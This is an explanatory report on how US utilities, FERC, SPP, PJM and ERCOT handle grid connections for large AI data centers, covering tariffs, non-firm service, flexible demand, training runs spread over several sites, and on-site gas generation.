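Critics say the tariffs drive data centers away. The Buckeye Institute argues that AEP Ohio treats its most promising customers as liabilities, and wants the Ohio Supreme Court to reverse the tariff. The manufacturers predicted that it would stifle economic development. The drop from 13.0 GW to 5.6 GW fits this account as well as AEP Ohio's. All of those developers had paid for a study, so they were more serious than most. Some may have left because of the 85 percent minimum, and others because the study showed high costs or a late date. Some may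 have built in another state, which would mean fewer data centers in Ohio but no less AI computing nationally.

The terms probably didn't drive away many frontier AI sites, because a minimum bill of around 1 to 2 percent of a site's capital cost per year is a minor expense for a company that expects to use the power. Large technology companies fought the terms in Ohio, but partly because dozens of other utilities were writing similar tariffs. A developer without a tenant would find it much harder to sign, and some of those developers' projects might have become AI sites.

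In Ohio, waiting for the tariff delayed projects more than its terms did. Developers could not get a new connection for 28 months, and the commission took 14 of those months to decide the case. Developers signed contracts within about seven months of the order. Other utilities can avoid most of this delay if they keep processing requests while regulators consider their tariffs.

There is less evidence that tariffs speed up serious projects. In principle they should, because engineers have fewer requests to study, fewer withdrawals force restudies, and a utility that holds collateral can order transformers earlier. But the Ohio projects that signed by February 2026 are due to start by 2030, so some may still wait about four years. AEP's September 2025 slides showed the new demand only beginning to ramp up in 2031. A tariff can shorten the paperwork, but it doesn't shorten the time it then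 takes to build lines, substations and power plants.

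## Who can change the connection rules, and what have they ordered?

State tariffs determine what a data center pays and what it owes if it leaves. Other rules determine how long engineers may spend on its request, and whether it can start on non-firm service while the utility finishes construction. The states and the federal government share authority over those other rules, and since October 2025 federal officials have tried to rewrite many of them.

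### Where federal authority ends

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales and leaves retail service to the states. States therefore regulate a household's connection, and FERC regulates the connection of a power plant that sells on the wholesale market. A data center on a high-voltage line falls partly under each, because it buys its power at retail but the line is part of the interstate grid. The cost of strengthening that grid goes into transmission rates that FERC regulates.

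A data center normally buys power from its utility, which requests transmission service on its behalf. In an order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claims exclusive authority over how grid operators and utilities study that request, because the study determines which upgrades they build and therefore what other customers pay for transmission. The states keep their authority over retail service and siting, and FERC declined to rule on whether it controls anything else about a large load's connection.

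For a 1 GW site in northern Virginia, FERC's rules would cover the connection study by PJM and the local utility, Dominion. The state commission would set the retail rate and approve new lines, and the county would decide on land use, so no single regulator could speed up the whole process.

In most of Texas, the legislature and the state's utility commission write nearly all the rules, because wholesale sales within ERCOT do not count as interstate commerce.

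### The Energy Department's proposal

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for a national rule covering loads above 20 MW. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would have given FERC jurisdiction over all large loads that connect to the interstate transmission system, and it listed fourteen principles for standard procedures.

One idea was to study a data center together with a nearby power plant. Suppose an 800 MW data center and an 800 MW gas plant apply to connect two substations apart. Engineers who study them separately may conclude that the region needs new lines to carry 800 MW away from the plant and others to bring 800 MW to the data center. A joint study would show that most of the power never leaves the area. The data center would still need another supply, or have to shut down, whenever the plant was out of service.

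FERC has not adopted a national rule. While considering the proposal, it decided narrower cases about PJM and SPP, and later used those decisions as models for the other grid operators.

### New services for sites next to power plants

On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's tariff was unjust because it did not make clear what a co-located data center had to do or pay. It told PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service, which FERC (2026) describes in a follow-up order. They would work as follows for a 500 MW data center at a nuclear plant:

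- **Interim non-firm service.** The utility requests ordinary firm service for all 500 MW. Until PJM and the utilities finish the necessary upgrades, the site can draw power from the grid when there is room.
- **Firm contract demand.** The site reserves a fixed amount, such as 100 MW, at all hours. It takes the other 400 MW from the plant and has to cut its use to 100 MW if the plant shuts down.
- **Non-firm contract demand.** The site may draw up to a fixed amount, but PJM can cut it back.

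A site that reserves only 100 MW needs fewer grid upgrades, so it may also connect sooner. FERC reasoned that requiring such a site to buy full service could lead utilities to build expensive lines that nobody needs. In return, the site must have equipment that keeps its draw within the approved amount. A co-located site that never takes power from the grid still needs transmission service with a limit of 0 MW.

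On June 18, 2026, FERC set some of the rates and terms for these services and told PJM to revise others. It also decided that sites with behind-the-meter generation should have an alternative to full service, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing* (2026). Under PJM's old rules, utilities could subtract any amount of such generation from the demand used to set their transmission charges. FERC accepted a 50 MW threshold for limiting this practice.

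### SPP's routes for large loads

SPP changed its rules before FERC ordered the other operators to reconsider theirs. In January 2026, FERC accepted SPP's process for what SPP calls high-impact large loads. The process covers new industrial and commercial sites of 50 MW or more on lines above 69 kilovolts, and of 10 MW or more on lower-voltage lines. SPP conducts up to three extra studies on a 90-day timeline.

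The applicant pays a nonrefundable $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if SPP has to simulate very fast electrical disturbances. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests, but all three payments total only 31 cents per kilowatt for a 1 GW site. That is about three times the minimum fee in Texas, where the queue kept growing, so the payments may not discourage many developers.

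After connecting, a site has to send SPP live data and change its demand by no more than 20 MW per minute. SPP's transmission operators must be able to disconnect it remotely.

SPP also created a faster connection process for power plants that serve one of these sites and are no more than two substations away. Because the plant is allowed to supply only that site, SPP needs to study only its effects on the local area.

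In June 2026, FERC accepted a third measure, a non-firm service for sites whose utilities cannot yet guarantee them power. For example, a utility might be able to guarantee only 150 MW to a 400 MW site until a new power plant and a stronger line are in place. The site could draw the other 250 MW when the grid has room, but SPP could cut that part at any time. SPP limits the service to seven years to encourage customers to secure firm service. New transmission takes four to eight years, so the limit is long enough for most lines but not the slowest.

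### The June 2026 orders

On June 18, FERC ordered six grid operators to defend their rules on large loads or propose new ones. The six are PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators for California, New England and New York (FERC, 2026). The orders do not cover areas without a grid operator, such as Memphis, where SpaceXAI has its Colossus sites.

Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that these "show-cause" orders did not themselves change any tariff. If an operator fails to justify its rules, FERC can find them unjust and set new ones. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would do so if the operators did not act, adding, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

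Analysts told Bloomberg Law that the orders protect FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). Sorg and Paullin wrote that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but had put the grid operators on a "short leash" (*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026).

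In the PJM order, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kilovolts and not co-located with a power plant. PJM had to respond on four subjects:

- how a utility applies for transmission service for a large load, how engineers study the request, and what rules the site must follow once it is running
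- how the public can see the cost of the upgrades, and how to stop that cost from falling on other customers
- whether sites that can limit their demand should get the three services that FERC had created for co-located sites
- how a power plant that serves a nearby data center can connect faster

FERC suggested limiting studies to 60 to 90 days. It also wanted engineers to consider faster alternatives to new lines, such as wires that carry more power on existing towers, which often take one to three years to install. In the earlier example of two 900 MW lines, upgrading each line to 1,100 MW would let the developer have all 500 MW as firm service. FERC didn't propose to require these technologies, but engineers who reject them would have to explain why.

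The operators had 60 days to answer and could ask for up to 90 more to prepare their own proposals, which moved the latest date to November 16. In July, FERC also set deadlines for reliability standards for data centers, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*.

### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan

PJM was already working on its shortage of power plants. In January 2026, its board decided that data centers could bring their own new generation to match their demand. In some circumstances, PJM would cut off new large loads that hadn't brought their own generation before calling on the customers it pays to reduce their use. The same day, the governors of PJM's 13 states and the White House called for similar measures. They wanted PJM to buy new capacity in a special auction and charge for it through the electricity suppliers of new data centers that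 had neither secured their own capacity nor agreed to interruptions.

Bringing enough capacity for a large site would be expensive. A 1 GW data center in PJM requires roughly 940 MW of accredited capacity, and covering that would take a combined-cycle gas plant of about 1,250 MW.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads, including the interim service for new ones and the bring-your-own-capacity rules. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), FERC kept two small pieces and objected mostly to the intrusion on state jurisdiction.

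Customers choose the non-firm services that FERC had ordered, usually to avoid waiting for a line. PJM's plan can look similar, but it would have imposed interruptions on data centers because the region had too few power plants, and the states have authority over retail service and the mix of plants.

PJM had planned to accept offers in the special auction from September 30 to October 21, but postponed it after FERC approved only part of the design, mainly because of concerns about who would pay (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, down from a target of 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

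A cut of more than 90 percent in a few months suggests that the earlier forecasts were poor. The new forecasts could be too low, because the governors wanted companies that supply new data centers to pay for the capacity, and that would give those companies a reason to forecast less demand.

### PJM's one-year study

On November 16, PJM proposed a process it calls Fast Energization. PJM has no load queue of its own and relies on utilities to report large loads for its forecast (PJM, 2026). Under the proposal, it would study power plants and transmission service for large loads together, and the projected time would fall from two years to one. It would also ask for money and proof of readiness earlier and offer data centers new transmission services (PJM, 2026).

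PJM's proposed one-year study would still take at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested. FERC will have to decide whether a slower study is acceptable if it covers more. PJM argues that new plants and lines aren't arriving fast enough and that its planners can influence only how quickly they are studied (Miller (2026), in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*).

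One case gives some support for studying energy projects and nearby demand together. Eolian, an energy developer, told FERC that PJM's study of one of its projects had left out expected demand nearby. The study therefore called for costly upgrades, and Eolian canceled the project, which it says could have served that demand.

The Corporate Energy Buyers Association, a trade group for companies that buy large amounts of power, opposes the proposal. Its director of transmission policy argued on December 1 that the plan would slow both new power plants and the connection of customers (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). The concern is reasonable because most projects in the generator queue withdraw, and a canceled plant could force engineers to redo the studies of data centers in the same group. Stricter entry requirements might reduce withdrawals, but PJM has not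 yet tested the combined process.

Four other operators also proposed changes that differ from PJM's (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Their plans focus on flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and making costs public (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). MISO had earlier told FERC that it planned a parallel study process for large loads and a special agreement for power plants that send no power into the wider grid.

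### Batch Zero in Texas

Texas could go further than PJM because the state controls both its wholesale and retail rules. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that introduced the study fee and the proof of site control, applies to loads of 75 MW or more. It also requires large sites that connect from 2026 on to have equipment that lets grid operators cut their power in an emergency. FERC had objected that PJM's plan to cut power to some data centers first intruded on state authority, an objection that doesn't apply to a state legislature.

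In Batch Zero, its first group study of large loads, ERCOT determines how much power each site can have, instead of letting the first site in an area take the available capacity. Developers also have to disclose similar requests elsewhere, under a provision ERCOT proposed in March 2026 and FERC cites as a model for PJM. This should reveal some of the duplicate requests counted in the queue totals.

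Batch Zero also allows withdrawal limits, which cap the power a site may take from the grid. Suppose a developer wants to run 1,000 MW of data centers but commits never to take more than 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT can then plan for 100 MW instead of 1,000, which fits within the 300 MW the lines can still carry in the two-line example. The developer has to supply the other 900 MW itself. If a 200 MW generator fails while the site is running at full power with no spare, the site must cut its demand by 200 MW almost immediately.

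A withdrawal limit solves the problem of weak lines more easily than the problem of power supply, because the developer still has to find turbines and fuel for 900 MW, and probably spare generators too.

### Objections over cost and speed

Many objections to faster connections concern who pays. PJM splits half the cost of a large regional line among all its utilities according to their share of demand, and assigns the other half based on estimates of who uses the line. If a line costs $600 million, a utility with 5 percent of the region's demand pays $15 million of the first half, even if the line mainly serves data centers in another state.

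Buckeye Power, the Ohio supplier that also criticized AEP Ohio's tariff, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth around Dominion's territory, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. The Kansas utility commission warned that its large-load tariff could not keep customers from paying for regional transmission lines built for data centers that never arrive.

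FERC's proposed remedy is a standard agreement with the utility that requests service for a large load. The utility would owe a minimum payment, backed by collateral, even if the data center used less power than planned or never opened. Because the payment would reduce what the owner of the lines collects from everyone else, it could also protect customers in other utilities' territories, which state tariffs generally can't do. A developer might have to post collateral twice, under both the state tariff and the federal agreement, and FERC asked for comments on whether one could replace the other.

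State regulators mainly asked for information. An Iowa commissioner said that if states can't see what is driving transmission costs, "we can't assign the cost to the causer." FERC proposed a searchable public list of the upgrades that large loads require, with their estimated costs. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel argued that the public should also know which companies are asking for power.

The utility AEP and an organization of state regulators in PJM's territory warned that consumers' prices could rise if data centers connect faster than power plants open. This risk is probably the best argument against simply shortening the queue, because PJM is already short of capacity.

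Data center companies mostly complain about delay and uncertainty. Microsoft told FERC that joint studies of data centers and power plants were necessary to keep pace with AI. Amazon complained that speculative requests make study results less accurate or delay other customers. Google and Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, pointed to SPP's route for power plants as a model. The companies therefore favor some of the entry requirements that hinder speculative developers.

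### How soon a site could benefit

The table shows which measures were in force in early December 2026 and when each could first help a site get power sooner. The dates are rough estimates based on the lead times given earlier.

| Measure | Status | Earliest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's national rule | Proposal only | None yet |
| PJM services for co-located sites | Ordered, but PJM had to revise some terms after June | When the remaining terms take effect |
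| SPP's 90-day studies | Accepted in January 2026 | 2026, for study results |
| SPP's non-firm service | Accepted in June 2026 | As soon as a site has its own substation |
| PJM's fast track for power plants | In force since July 2026 | About 2030 for a new gas plant |
| PJM's plan to cut some large loads first | Mostly rejected in October 2026 | None |
| PJM's special capacity auction | Delayed and revised | 2030 or later for new gas plants |
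| PJM's one-year study | Filing only | Study results in 2028 |
| ERCOT's Batch Zero | Final list of projects still due | 2027 |

PJM's fast track accepts up to ten large power plants or plant upgrades a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). Since a gas plant takes about 44 months to develop, one that entered in July 2026 would open in early 2030, though an upgrade could be ready sooner.

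FERC normally has 60 days to act on a proposal like PJM's, so a decision on the one-year study could come in mid-January 2027. If the first study started soon afterward, developers would get their results in early 2028, and most construction would start only then.

Non-firm service could save more time than a shorter study. Suppose a site's substation takes two years to build and the new line it needs takes six. Cutting the study from two years to one would bring the site online one year earlier. Non-firm service could bring it online up to four years earlier, as soon as the substation was ready, if the existing lines have room in most hours and the company accepts interruptions. SPP already offers non-firm service. In PJM, FERC has ordered it for co-located sites, but it is still a proposal for other data centers.

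## Can flexible demand or training spread over several sites ease the limit?

Non-firm service helps only companies that can reduce their power use when the grid is short of supply. An AI company might also work around a limited grid connection by dividing one training run among several smaller sites. Both approaches rely on capacity the grid already has but rarely uses.

### Spare capacity outside the peak

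*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimates that the grid has room for 76 GW of flexible demand. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that serve 95 percent of the country's peak. In each region, they took the highest summer and winter demand as the limits of what the grid could supply. They then added a constant new demand to every hour and counted anything above those limits as power the new customers would have to give up.

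In the earlier example of a region with a 20 GW peak, a new 1 GW data center could run at full power whenever other customers used 19 GW or less. If they used 19.4 GW, the data center would have to cut 0.4 GW. The curtailment rate is the energy the site gives up in a year, divided by the energy it would use at full power all year. Norris and colleagues calculated how much new demand would produce a given average rate.

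| Curtailment rate | New demand | Equivalent hours at zero power | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 | 1,848 |

A curtailment rate of 0.25 percent is equivalent to switching the site off for about 22 hours a year (0.0025 × 8,760). Most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over 85 hours, with an average cut of about 26 percent. The average event lasts 1.7 hours, which implies about 50 events a year. In nearly 90 percent of the affected hours, the new customers would keep at least half their power.

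The 76 GW is close to the 84 GW that SemiAnalysis expects new data centers to need in 2030. But that room is fixed, and each flexible site that connects uses some of it. Norris and colleagues call their analysis a first-order assessment. They didn't model transmission lines or how quickly power plants can start and change their output, and they counted no new plants. They used peak demand as a stand-in for the hours when the grid is most likely to run short, which is less accurate in regions with a lot of solar power.

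Some of the estimate's assumptions make it too low, since regions keep reserves above their past peaks and real data centers don't draw full power all year. But the estimate also leaves out transmission lines, which is probably the more important gap.

### Models that include the lines

Wu and colleagues modeled three data centers on a standard 118-node test grid for a full year. Without flexibility, the grid could host 4,635 MW of data centers. Delaying non-urgent jobs raised this by 21 percent, and moving users' requests between the sites raised it by 5 percent. Doing both raised it by 34 percent, to 6,232 MW, without any new lines. The combined gain was 362 MW more than the sum of the separate gains, because moving requests uses spare grid capacity in other places while delaying jobs uses it at other hours.

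*To Defer or To Shift?* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) found less consistent benefits in models of a small test grid and a 240-node version of the western American grid. Flexible AI demand cut the cost of building and running the grid by 3 to 21 percent, depending on where the data centers were and how congested the lines were. Delaying jobs by more than three hours added little benefit. Flexibility sometimes led the model to build more power plants, because moving demand made cheap plants more worthwhile.

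Unlike the two studies above, *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins, 2025) used a real utility's transmission data. It modeled six hypothetical 500 MW sites on the system of an unnamed utility in PJM, according to Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC's data center fast lane*. Each site received part of its power as firm service and part as service the utility could cut back, and it had to bring enough accredited capacity to cover the firm part.

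Flexible connections shortened the wait by as much as five years, according to Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. They saved less on supply costs. Firm service for 1 GW added $764 million, and making 20 percent of the service interruptible cut that by $78 million, or about 10 percent, Utility Dive reported. Two of the three organizations behind the study sell energy software, so they have an interest in flexible connections. Five years was the best case among six sites in one utility's territory, so the study can't show how common that result would be.

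### Tests on working clusters

In May 2025, researchers cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips in a commercial data center in Phoenix by 25 percent for three hours during the local peak in electricity demand. Software from Emerald AI slowed chips, paused jobs and gave some jobs fewer chips (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025, *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*). In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its agreed performance limits.

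Those limits were loose for training. The researchers sorted jobs into four groups, which allowed a slowdown of 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent over three to six hours, and put the pretraining jobs in the 50 percent group. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the chips were rated at about 100 kilowatts in total, a ten-thousandth of a 1 GW campus.

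A later trial in London ran for five days on a 130-kilowatt cluster with 96 newer chips. National Grid and EPRI sent requests modeled on real events, some without warning, and the cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets. It cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds in one run, and sustained cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours in others. According to *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed the others.

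A frontier training run is usually the high-priority job. These tests are good evidence that a site with a mix of work can protect its most important job, but much weaker evidence about a site that gives nearly all its chips to one run. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) cites a demonstration at a larger site, the 96 MW Aurora facility, which adjusted its demand to changing limits from the grid operator.

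### What a run loses when it slows or stops

The chips in a large training run work in lockstep, so one slow group holds up the rest. A company that needs to cut the run's power therefore has to slow all the chips together or pause the run.

Lu and Xu assume that a cluster's power rises in a straight line with its speed, from its idle level. If idle chips draw 20 percent of their maximum power, a 25 percent cut from that maximum leaves 55 of the 80 percentage points above idle, so the run slows by about 31 percent. The loss can be smaller in practice, because lowering a chip's clock speed also lowers its voltage. But in Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues found that pretraining lost more speed than other work at moderate power limits.

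To pause a training run, the company saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, and reloads it later. If the power fails without warning, the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint. Colangelo and colleagues treat the overhead of checkpoints as negligible because grid emergencies are rare and training jobs last days or weeks.

Limits on how fast a site may change its demand could lead to more lost training time than checkpointing does. At 20 MW per minute, a 1 GW site needs 50 minutes to shut down and 50 minutes to return to full power. It averages half power during those 100 minutes, so each pause loses the equivalent of 50 minutes at full power. Fifty pauses a year would lose about 42 hours, in addition to the 85 hours of the events themselves.

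If all 50 events fell within one 100-day run, pausing for each one would delay the run by about five days. Under Lu and Xu's assumption, slowing the chips just enough to meet each cut would delay it by about 27 hours. Either delay is short compared with a wait of several years for a new line.

Batteries can cover many events without slowing the run. A 1 GW site under the 0.25 percent rate would give up about 440 megawatt-hours in an average event. A four-hour, 500 MW battery stores more than four times that, and could handle nearly all the hours in which the site keeps at least half its power. It would not last through a ten-hour event like those in the London test, and it has to recharge between events. Backup generators can run longer, but pollution rules restrict their use.

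*From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that a battery can also smooth an AI site's sudden swings in demand, which can reach hundreds of megawatts in seconds.

### The cost of idle chips

Companies have had little reason to accept such cuts. Norris and colleagues note that payments for reducing demand have usually been too small to make up for the lost work. The loss is even greater for an AI site, because its chips cost far more than its electricity.

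Epoch AI's cost figures for a 10 GW cluster come to about $24 billion per gigawatt, with $15 billion for servers and $9 billion for buildings. If the servers last five years and the buildings 15, each gigawatt costs about $410,000 an hour whether it runs or not. Its electricity, at $50 per megawatt-hour, costs $50,000 an hour. Shutting down a gigawatt for 22 hours would save $1.1 million of electricity but waste about $9 million of server and building time.

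This is a good argument against volunteering for cuts at a site that already has firm service, but it is much weaker when flexibility brings an earlier connection. A site that opens one month sooner gains about 730 hours, roughly what it would lose in 33 years of cuts at 22 hours a year. Jesse Jenkins, who co-wrote the Princeton study, made the same point to Energy Connects, saying "that's a lot of revenue and a lot of compute time."

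Cuts could be much more frequent where a local line is weak. Lu and Xu simulated a gigawatt site that connected without any grid upgrades. Their control software reduced curtailment from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, and the site still completed 98.1 percent of the frontier training work because smaller training jobs took most of the cuts and a battery covered others. Over a year, 2.8 percent would equal about 245 hours at zero power, 11 times the amount in the 76 GW estimate. Opening a year earlier would still make up for about 36 years of such cuts, but a company with a good alternative site might choose it instead.

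OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, will need about 3,200 MW, and up to 1,000 MW of that will be flexible under a 25-year agreement, according to Georgia Power (2026), the utility that will serve it. OpenAI's head of energy policy told Axios that a year earlier another large company was still defending "five nines," or 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. "I don't think anybody's doing that now," he said (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*).

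Flexibility has not made the Georgia site quick to connect. Its power will arrive in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). The campus is also half the size of the 6.4 GW of spare room that Norris and colleagues found across the whole Southern Company system, which includes Georgia Power, at the 0.25 percent curtailment rate. A few campuses this large could use up a region's spare room.

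### Why distant sites need fast links

Training adjusts a model in many small steps. In each step, the chips process a large batch of data and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter. In data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. If training is synchronous, all the sites must combine their gradients before any of them starts the next step.

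The exchange takes roughly the signal's travel time plus the size of the model divided by the capacity of the link. A model with 72 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Sending that over an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 32 hours at every step. A large run might need more than a million steps, so the sites need dedicated fiber between them.

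### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) works out what a training run spread over several sites would need. It describes a run across a dozen sites, but its detailed design uses 23. Each is next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, in an area from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. Together the sites would draw 10 GW and train a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days, using 100 times the compute of Grok 4.

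The run would take about 1.8 million steps of roughly five seconds each. Epoch AI wanted each exchange of gradients to take less than 250 milliseconds, which would add at most 5 percent, or five days, to the training time. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to cross the 4,800 km of fiber connecting the sites. Sending the gradients over links of 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds more, which meets the target. Those links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

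Fiber links between the sites would cost about $410 million, including about $290 million to lay the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion cost of the data center buildings, which excludes the servers.

Epoch AI concludes that the difficulty of finding power is unlikely to slow AI scaling significantly. Its network calculation is convincing, but the power supply is less certain. The largest of the 23 plants, in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of its possible annual output because it runs mainly when local demand peaks. A data center there would need to cut its demand during those hours, when other customers need the plant. Training across these sites would therefore depend on flexible demand as well as fast links. Epoch AI also doubts that these plants would have that much spare capacity.

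All 23 sites would also be large loads under the most common definitions, so each would need its own study, substation and agreement. Smaller sites may get through this process faster. Epoch AI gives a 55-month wait for requests above 200 MW, but this is probably the same figure that others have taken from the queue for power plants, so it is weak evidence about data centers.

Spreading a training run over several sites has other drawbacks. More links mean more points of failure, and fiber that crosses several states needs many permits. A new training method that required more communication might work only at a single site. So Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first and to spread runs over many sites only when they can't find enough power in one place.

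Such a campus could be hard to place even at well under 10 GW. Bashir and colleagues calculate that a 10 GW site would equal 6 percent of peak demand in PJM, 12 percent in ERCOT and 39 percent in New England.

### Runs across linked campuses

Companies had trained models in more than one building before Epoch AI published its design. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Google DeepMind also trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, though it's not clear how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The article also quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

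Microsoft has said it wants a network for large-scale training across distant regions, and its Fairwater campuses are meant to be part of it. By December 2025, Microsoft, Google and others were building linked gigawatt-scale data centers that could split a 10 GW run into ten 1 GW blocks, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). These companies are linking a few very large campuses, rather than many medium ones as in the 23-site design.

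These reports are good evidence that large companies are preparing for such runs. They don't give the power or speed of any run across distant gigawatt campuses, so it's still uncertain how much efficiency a company loses at that scale.

Newer kinds of training may lose less from being spread over several sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and separate sites can produce those attempts with little communication between them. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as the hardest case for its design, and it expects much of the compute at that scale to be used for work that is easier to spread out.

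### The largest run and total AI capacity

Flexible demand mainly raises the total amount of AI computing that the grid can support. Inference and small training jobs are the easiest to move or delay, so a company can cut them first to keep a frontier run at the same site powered. Flexibility lets the largest run start earlier at a single campus, but the run loses perhaps one to five days in 100. Flexibility does not help a site that is still waiting for its substation.

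Linking sites can greatly increase the size of the largest training run. A company with four linked 1 GW campuses could train with 4 GW, the bottom of EPRI's range for 2030, even if no utility could supply that much to one place. Linking does little to increase the total power available, because each site still needs its own supply, but it makes smaller pockets of spare capacity useful for frontier training.

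But the company would have to clear most other work from all four campuses for about three months. Final training runs usually use only a small part of a developer's computing, so a linked run makes sense mainly for a company that has a much larger fleet or is willing to delay its research and turn away users.

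## Can AI companies generate their own power instead?

A company can use the grid's spare capacity or add power by building a plant next to its data center. IFP, a think tank, argued in 2024 that on-site generation was the most viable way to build 5 GW training clusters in the United States within five years, because new transmission lines and grid-connected plants would take too long. Developers have since announced a large amount of on-site generation, mostly gas, but have built only a small part of it.

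### Bridges, islands and shared plants

Most developers of on-site plants intend them to run the data center until the grid connection is ready, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The plants can then serve as backup. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report from the energy data firm Cleanview, that Crusoe finished the ten gas turbines at Stargate Abilene in January 2026 and plans about 1 GW of on-site generation, so that OpenAI can start large training runs before the full grid connection arrives. The turbines can later replace the emergency diesel generators that data centers normally keep, which cost about $1 million per megawatt.

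An islanded data center never connects to the grid. The Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Microsoft has agreed to use part of the first phase, is planned to run off-grid on 2 GW of gas engines. Firms such as VoltaGrid build and run power plants for off-grid sites and sell the sites electricity under long contracts, much as a utility would.

A hybrid site generates most of its power but keeps a small grid connection. In Texas, a withdrawal limit allows this arrangement, which lets a developer run more computing on the same lines. ERCOT doesn't present it as a faster way to connect.

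Some developers put data centers next to an existing power plant instead of building a new one. Amazon has a 20-year contract for 1,200 MW at Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas, and will reach the full amount by 2032. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2,900 MW of co-location projects in Texas. Co-location avoids the wait for new generators, but it takes power that the plant was selling to other customers, so regulators review it closely.

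### What developers can buy

Gas generators differ mainly in size and speed of delivery. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, while industrial turbines are designed for use on the ground. Reciprocating engines work like car engines but are much larger. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

Most of the figures below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). They date from December 2025, when prices and delivery times were rising for every type in the table. The combined-cycle cost and the solar row are rough estimates.

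| Equipment | Unit size | Cost per kW | Delivery | Installation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | Long order books |
| Industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks for small units | Lower efficiency, slower start |
| High-speed engines | 3–5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks for truck-mounted units | Hundreds of engines to maintain |
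| Medium-speed engines | 7–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months | Heavy |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Main maker produces about 1 GW a year | Weeks | Cost, and cells that last 5–6 years |
| Large combined-cycle plants | 250 MW to over 1 GW | About $2,000–2,500 | 2028 or later | 24–30 months | Slow to build, hard to back up |
| Solar with batteries | Any | About $8,400 | 1–2 years with installation | Included | Land, long cloudy spells |

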